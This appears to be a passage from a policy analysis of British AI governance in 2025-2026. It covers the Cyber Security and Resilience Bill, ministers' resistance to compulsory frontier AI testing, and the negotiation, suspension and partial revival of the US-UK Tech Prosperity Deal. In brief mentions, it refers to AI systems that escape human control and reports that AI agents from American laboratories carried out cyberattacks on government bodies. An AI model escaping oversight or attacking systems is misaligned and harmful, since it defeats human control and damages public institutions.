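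Weeks later, on 12 October, the government said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, instead of a separate AI bill, to protect essential services from AI, including systems that escape human control. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". An amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with secondary legislation and a consultation to come.

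*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gave a more alarming account. Smith, who opposed the clause, wrote that ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to carry out tests and punish those that refused. A developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relied on its model. How intrusive the powers prove will depend on the secondary legislation. The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when Burnham was still promising to pass it.

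The October clause is the best evidence from after Kyle's departure for the independent-choice explanation. It would expose American companies to British inspection, the kind of burden Vance had complained about, and a government mainly interested in courting those companies would have avoided it. Ministers also had a clear security reason to act, since Breese reported that AI agents from American laboratories had recently carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. But the clause applies because an essential service uses a model, whereas Kyle's bill would have applied before anyone used it.

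The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had taken over scrutiny of AI in the Commons. In its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs from three parties found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see new models before release, or that a company would act if AISI judged a model less safe than the company did. The ten gaps they listed include the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and of any power to halt their deployment.

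Burnham's response was mostly international. On 30 November he told senior MPs that AI able to improve itself without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point", and he called for a global agreement that humans must always keep control. He wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers managed their risks. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help without requiring them to accept it. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, noted that he had not committed to new AI laws.

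A week later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why the government did not want an AI bill. He was responding to calls for compulsory independent testing (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He thought no single country could pass such a law, and that trying might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 2026).

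Kyle's bill would have let AISI find out what a model could do before the British public could use it. Reynolds was right that Parliament cannot stop a laboratory in California from building a model, but the bill was never meant to do that, and most of the leading developers were already American when Kyle promised it.

The worry about access is more serious, and it had grown since 2024. In July 2026 MPs warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", and the Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) linked the warning to recent American restrictions. It is less clear that a testing law would make access much worse. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had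 no frontier AI law, while the EU, whose law is far broader than a testing law, had a rate only four percentage points higher. An average over all releases may hide what happens to the most powerful models, but it does not suggest that a law no stricter than the existing voluntary code would cut Britain off.

Reynolds's reasoning best fits the competition explanation, with access to American models now mattering as much as American investment. It is also partly consistent with deference, because both the US government and the companies can withhold a model. It fits independent choice less well. By December 2026 the prime minister was calling uncontrolled AI an urgent danger, while his business secretary was arguing against compulsory tests partly because of how others might react.

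## The Tech Prosperity Deal: preparation, terms and results

On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit, Trump and Starmer signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Britain was trying to secure the access to American AI that Reynolds worried in 2026 about losing. Liz Kendall had already replaced Kyle at DSIT, so any credit or blame he deserves is for his work before the reshuffle and for a trip he made to Washington straight after it.

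### Who prepared the deal

The Tech Prosperity Deal began as a companion to a trade agreement. On 8 May 2025 the two governments published the general terms of the Economic Prosperity Deal, a non-binding document in which the United States offered a 10% tariff on 100,000 British cars and Britain offered tariff-free quotas for American beef and ethanol. The White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025) also says the governments were "continuing discussions toward a transformative technology partnership", so talks on technology had already begun.

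Kyle was working towards a deal of this kind by March, when he toured the United States to meet OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Vantage. Electronic Specifier's *Peter Kyle pushes for stronger US-UK AI ties* reported that one purpose of the tour was to work on "a new economic deal centred on advanced technologies". The UK Government also wanted the companies to treat Britain as their "Silicon Valley home from home". This is good contemporary evidence that he helped prepare the deal, but it does not name any American official he negotiated with. Kyle had contact with the US government before Trump returned to office. He met Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's commerce secretary, at a G7 meeting in Rome, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with United Kingdom Secretary of State*.

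His dealings with the companies are much better documented. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings with seven American technology companies between January and March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. DSIT's (2025) log for April to June shows that Kyle met OpenAI twice in six days, Amazon "to discuss investment", Palantir about its work, and the AI search company Perplexity about the government's "pro-innovation approach". On 21 July he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a separate memorandum on the economic and social benefits of AI (OpenAI, 2025).

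The increase in early 2025 coincided with Trump's return, but also with the launch of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which gave companies a reason to talk to Kyle about data centres. Ministers and senior officials had already held 161 meetings with technology executives and lobbyists in the second half of 2024, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. This pattern fits the competition explanation better than the deference one.

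Kyle was unapologetic about meeting technology companies, saying in *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London* that it "is the job". He said he had held 28 such meetings in six months, "around twice a week", though that is closer to once a week.

No 10 held its own talks with US tech companies through Varun Chandra, Starmer's chief business adviser, who had 16 private meetings with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta in the year to October 2025. According to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*, which drew on the Guardian, the meetings covered AI regulation, data centre approvals and the Trump administration. Chandra also joined Kyle's roundtable with American and British companies on 13 June.

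Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington from February 2025, was the deal's most visible advocate. In May he urged the two countries to build on their trade deal and cooperate on AI against China, according to LBC's *UK and US should cooperate on AI to counter China ‘threat’* (2025). In July he offered light regulation to an American audience as a reason to make the deal, arguing that Britain, unlike the EU, could regulate technology in a "friendly way" (Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025)). This is the clearest link between Britain's regulatory stance and the partnership, although Mandelson spoke of an affinity with American technology companies, not with the president.

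On 11 September, his last day as ambassador, Mandelson wrote to colleagues that the partnership was "my personal pride and joy". The government released the email in March 2026. The campaign group Foxglove pointed out that Mandelson had kept a stake in Global Counsel, a lobbying firm whose clients had included OpenAI and Palantir, and that neither client appeared in the government's checks before his appointment. In *UK Government must disclose Mandelson’s role in UK-US tech deal* (2026), Foxglove asked ministers to explain what he had done and how they had managed the conflict of interest. The email is weak evidence of who negotiated which clause, but together with his public campaigning it suggests that the embassy was very important to the deal.

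Two days after the reshuffle, the government announced that Kyle would fly to Washington to "make progress" on the partnership. He was to discuss its AI section with the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and its senior AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan (UK Government's *Business Secretary flies to Washington on first official visit* (2025)). On the day of the signing, Kyle said in *Business Secretary sets out ambition to build on momentum of State Visit* (2025) that he had gone "to close the deal".

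In November he gave his old department more credit, telling MPs that "it was DSIT that negotiated the deal", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *The Work of the Department for Business and Trade* (2025). By June 2026 he was saying "We did [the U.S. deal] in three months", according to Martuscelli's *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (2026). Three months may be right for the final negotiation, but it leaves out the talks already "continuing" between the governments in May. Kyle ran the department that negotiated most of the deal and then helped to finish it from another. The evidence does not show that the deal was his personal creation.

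### The AI clauses

BritishAmerican Business' *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal* counts 27 commitments in the memorandum, eight of which concern AI. Three of the eight cover research and did not require Britain to change its position on regulation. Science agencies in both countries intend to run joint programmes on AI for biotechnology, medicine and fusion energy, and to share computing time through existing national schemes. They also plan to work together on automated laboratories, and NASA and the UK Space Agency plan to develop AI models for missions to the Moon and Mars.

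The fourth commitment is to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to support the adoption of American and British AI. The full text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, does not define "pro-innovation". British ministers had already been using the phrase for their own AI strategy since 2022. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape how British law develops. If it does, the effect will be political, because a minister who wants a strict AI law will have to explain to Washington why it counts as pro-innovation.

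The fifth commits the governments to promote American and British exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The wording is reciprocal, but Kratsios described only American exports, with the United States "exporting its world-class tech stack", according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). His description is probably closer to the commercial reality, because American companies design most of the leading chips and models. Two shorter commitments cover secure infrastructure and hardware, and worker training.

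Under the last AI commitment, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are to work towards best practice in measuring AI models and setting standards for them, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. Their "shared mission" is to "promote secure AI innovation".

The word "safety" does not appear in the AI section, although the governments promise the highest standards of safety in the nuclear section. The White House said that the deal "refocuses" the institutes' partnership, but the memorandum does not use that word. The commitment to understand the capabilities of advanced models still allows the research on dangerous capabilities that Kyle had described in Munich.

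The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either side can end it by giving notice. Unusually, the third section provides that the memorandum becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal. Britain had therefore agreed that cooperation on AI could wait for progress in negotiations about beef, steel and digital trade.

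### The £31 billion and the larger figures

American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain as Trump arrived. These pledges were not strictly part of the Tech Prosperity Deal, since the memorandum names no company and gives no investment figure, and the companies did not sign it. *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments* (Nolan, 2025), which lists Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI among the investors, nevertheless presented the pledges as part of the deal. The UK Government encouraged the confusion by announcing the pact and the pledges in one press release, which said the companies were backing the "historic agreement" with their money.

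The larger total of £250 billion, which appears in The European's *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge*, has even less to do with AI. Kyle's speech on 18 September shows what totals of that size included. He said the visit had added about $300 billion to investment between the two countries. A good part of that money was leaving Britain. His examples included Bank of America's expansion, laboratories in Cambridge, and $30 billion that the British drug company GSK would spend in the United States.

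In November Kyle told MPs that "£300 billion-worth of commercial activity" would flow from the Tech Prosperity Deal. Eight weeks earlier the total had been $300 billion, or about £220 billion at the exchange rate in Nolan's article. Either the total had grown by more than a third or Kyle had used the same number with pounds in place of dollars. In the same hearing he put the investment that came to Britain with Trump's visit at £150 billion. When Dan Aldridge, a Labour MP, asked what mechanisms would track delivery, Kyle named the department in charge but no mechanism.

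### Investment, dependence and freedom to regulate

For supporters, the main benefit was computing capacity that Britain could not easily pay for itself. Nvidia said it would deploy 120,000 advanced chips in the country, its largest European project, and OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a computing project with the British company Nscale. In *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal*, the CBI, a business lobby group, called the announcements "a vote of confidence" in Britain and said they could unlock billions. This argument is reasonable, but it supports the pledges more than the memorandum, because companies wanted British sites, power and customers and might have invested without a government text. The state visit probably affected when they made their announcements, and perhaps how large they made them sound.

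A second argument is that Britain kept its influence over AI through joint testing. The agreement recognised AISI's role, which had some value because the Trump administration disliked the language of AI safety. But the partnership between the institutes already existed, and the memorandum gives AISI no right to access models. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so access still depended on the companies' consent.

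Critics thought the deal would make Britain dependent on the US. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* asked how "sovereign" Britain's infrastructure could be if American companies paid for, built and ran it. *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), from the law firm Hogan Lovells, raised the possibility of a "kill switch" that would let someone else control how the infrastructure was used. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* accused the government of signing a document without real commitments and of selling out British talent to Big Tech.

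Those two complaints are compatible. The memorandum does not oblige Britain to buy anything American, but if Britain fills its data centres with American equipment and software, switching will be expensive. *The UK's £31bn tech deal with the US might sound great*, an essay reposted on e-mc2.gr, conceded that Britain needs American investment for advanced AI, but argued that ministers should manage it so that it does not crowd out British companies.

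Others suspected secret concessions. Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now said, "We don't know what we have given away," and feared for British regulation and the digital services tax (Common Dreams). Later events mostly contradicted this suspicion, as within three months the United States was complaining that Britain had not given way on regulation or the tax.

### The suspension

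For years, American officials had wanted Britain to scrap its digital services tax. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises about £800 million a year, mainly from American companies. Trump's first administration threatened tariffs over it. In February 2025 Trump again threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes and regulations discriminated against American companies (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*).

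Starmer's government came close to cutting the tax in return for lower tariffs, but kept it. Mandelson said in May 2025 that the Americans had raised it in the trade talks and that "what they suggested wasn't acceptable to us, so it's not in the deal" (BBC's *Trade deal platform for going further*). The Trump administration also disliked the Online Safety Act, which requires technology companies to protect users from harmful content.

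In November 2025, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked Kyle why American officials were warning that the trade agreement was "in danger of going off the rails". Kyle replied, "I honestly don't know", and called the talks "extremely functional". Five weeks later, news broke that Washington had suspended work on the Tech Prosperity Deal. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) reported American grievances over digital regulation, food standards and rules on industrial goods. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* identified the digital services tax and the Online Safety Act as likely targets.

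Kratsios said that work would resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal. As TechInformed observed, this points to the memorandum's starting condition. The United States could say that the condition had not yet been met, without having to break or cancel anything.

The American complaint about food was somewhat at odds with the two governments' affirmation in May that imports must comply with the importing country's health standards. But they had also promised to work on better access for farmers, and the general terms left so much to later negotiation that either side could accuse the other of delay.

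Kyle was by then responsible for the trade side of the dispute. He had held talks in Washington the week before with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. They discussed whisky and steel tariffs and critical minerals, and expected to meet again in January, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. The government said it remained committed to the deal but did not announce a concession on the tax or on online safety.

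### A partial revival

Talks restarted in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but the two sides remained deadlocked over the tax and online safety. Private pledges then began to weaken. In April OpenAI stepped back from its British investment, which City AM's *Peter Kyle touts US opportunities as OpenAI pauses UK investment* described as a pause. Kirkwood wrote in October that companies had abandoned pledges linked to the deal. Kyle, about to lead a trade mission to California, still saw a "really great economic set of opportunities" between the countries. In June he proposed a similar deal with the EU, even though OpenAI had already stepped back.

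Burnham had suggested before taking office that he would enforce technology rules more firmly than Starmer. Days before he became prime minister, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August his government said it was willing to discuss the digital services tax, though Politico reported that the government meant to keep the tax until an international replacement existed. The tax was still in force in October, while Trump was threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduced digital taxes.

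In September 2026 the two countries revived the deal in a narrower form, with an agreement on fusion energy and a partnership on AI for defence. The defence partnership joins a Ministry of Defence taskforce with the Pentagon's digital and AI office to develop systems that both countries' forces can use and to protect critical infrastructure (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)). Defence was among the easiest areas to restart because the two militaries already worked closely together and the tax was unrelated to it.

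### What closeness on AI had bought

By the time the British and American governments published the trade terms in May 2025, Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, renamed AISI and delayed the AI bill. Britain was the first country to reach such an agreement with Trump, and Kyle credited Starmer's "cool-headed approach". Closeness on AI may have contributed to the goodwill between the two governments. But the general terms don't mention AI regulation, and Britain's concessions in them were on goods such as beef and ethanol. Nothing in the text indicates that the Americans lowered tariffs in return for British restraint on AI.

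Although the two governments largely agreed on AI, Washington was willing to hold up cooperation on it to put pressure on Britain in disputes over food and taxes. Britain had already adopted an AI policy that Washington liked, so it had little left to offer on that subject.

The dispute also complicates the deference explanation. The Americans openly objected to the digital services tax and the Online Safety Act and backed their objections with threats of tariffs, but Britain kept both. It delayed the AI bill, although nobody has shown that the Americans asked for that. This may be because the tax raised money and weakening online safety would have angered parents and campaigners, whereas the bill was easy to delay. A government that wanted to please Trump while conceding as little as possible would have behaved this way, but so would one that cared mainly about AI investment and saw no connection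 between it and a tax on search engines.

Burnham's first visit to the United States as prime minister offers a rough comparison. Piper (2026) reported in *UK's Burnham heads to US with pragmatism in mind for Trump meeting* that he had promised to press British interests even where they conflicted with Trump's. According to Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, his September 2026 speech to the United Nations combined the defence AI partnership with a push for global AI rules that Trump rejects. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want the partnership, and British diplomats had spent the summer offering reassurance. Still, Washington agreed to cooperate on AI while Burnham openly disagreed with it about how to govern the technology.
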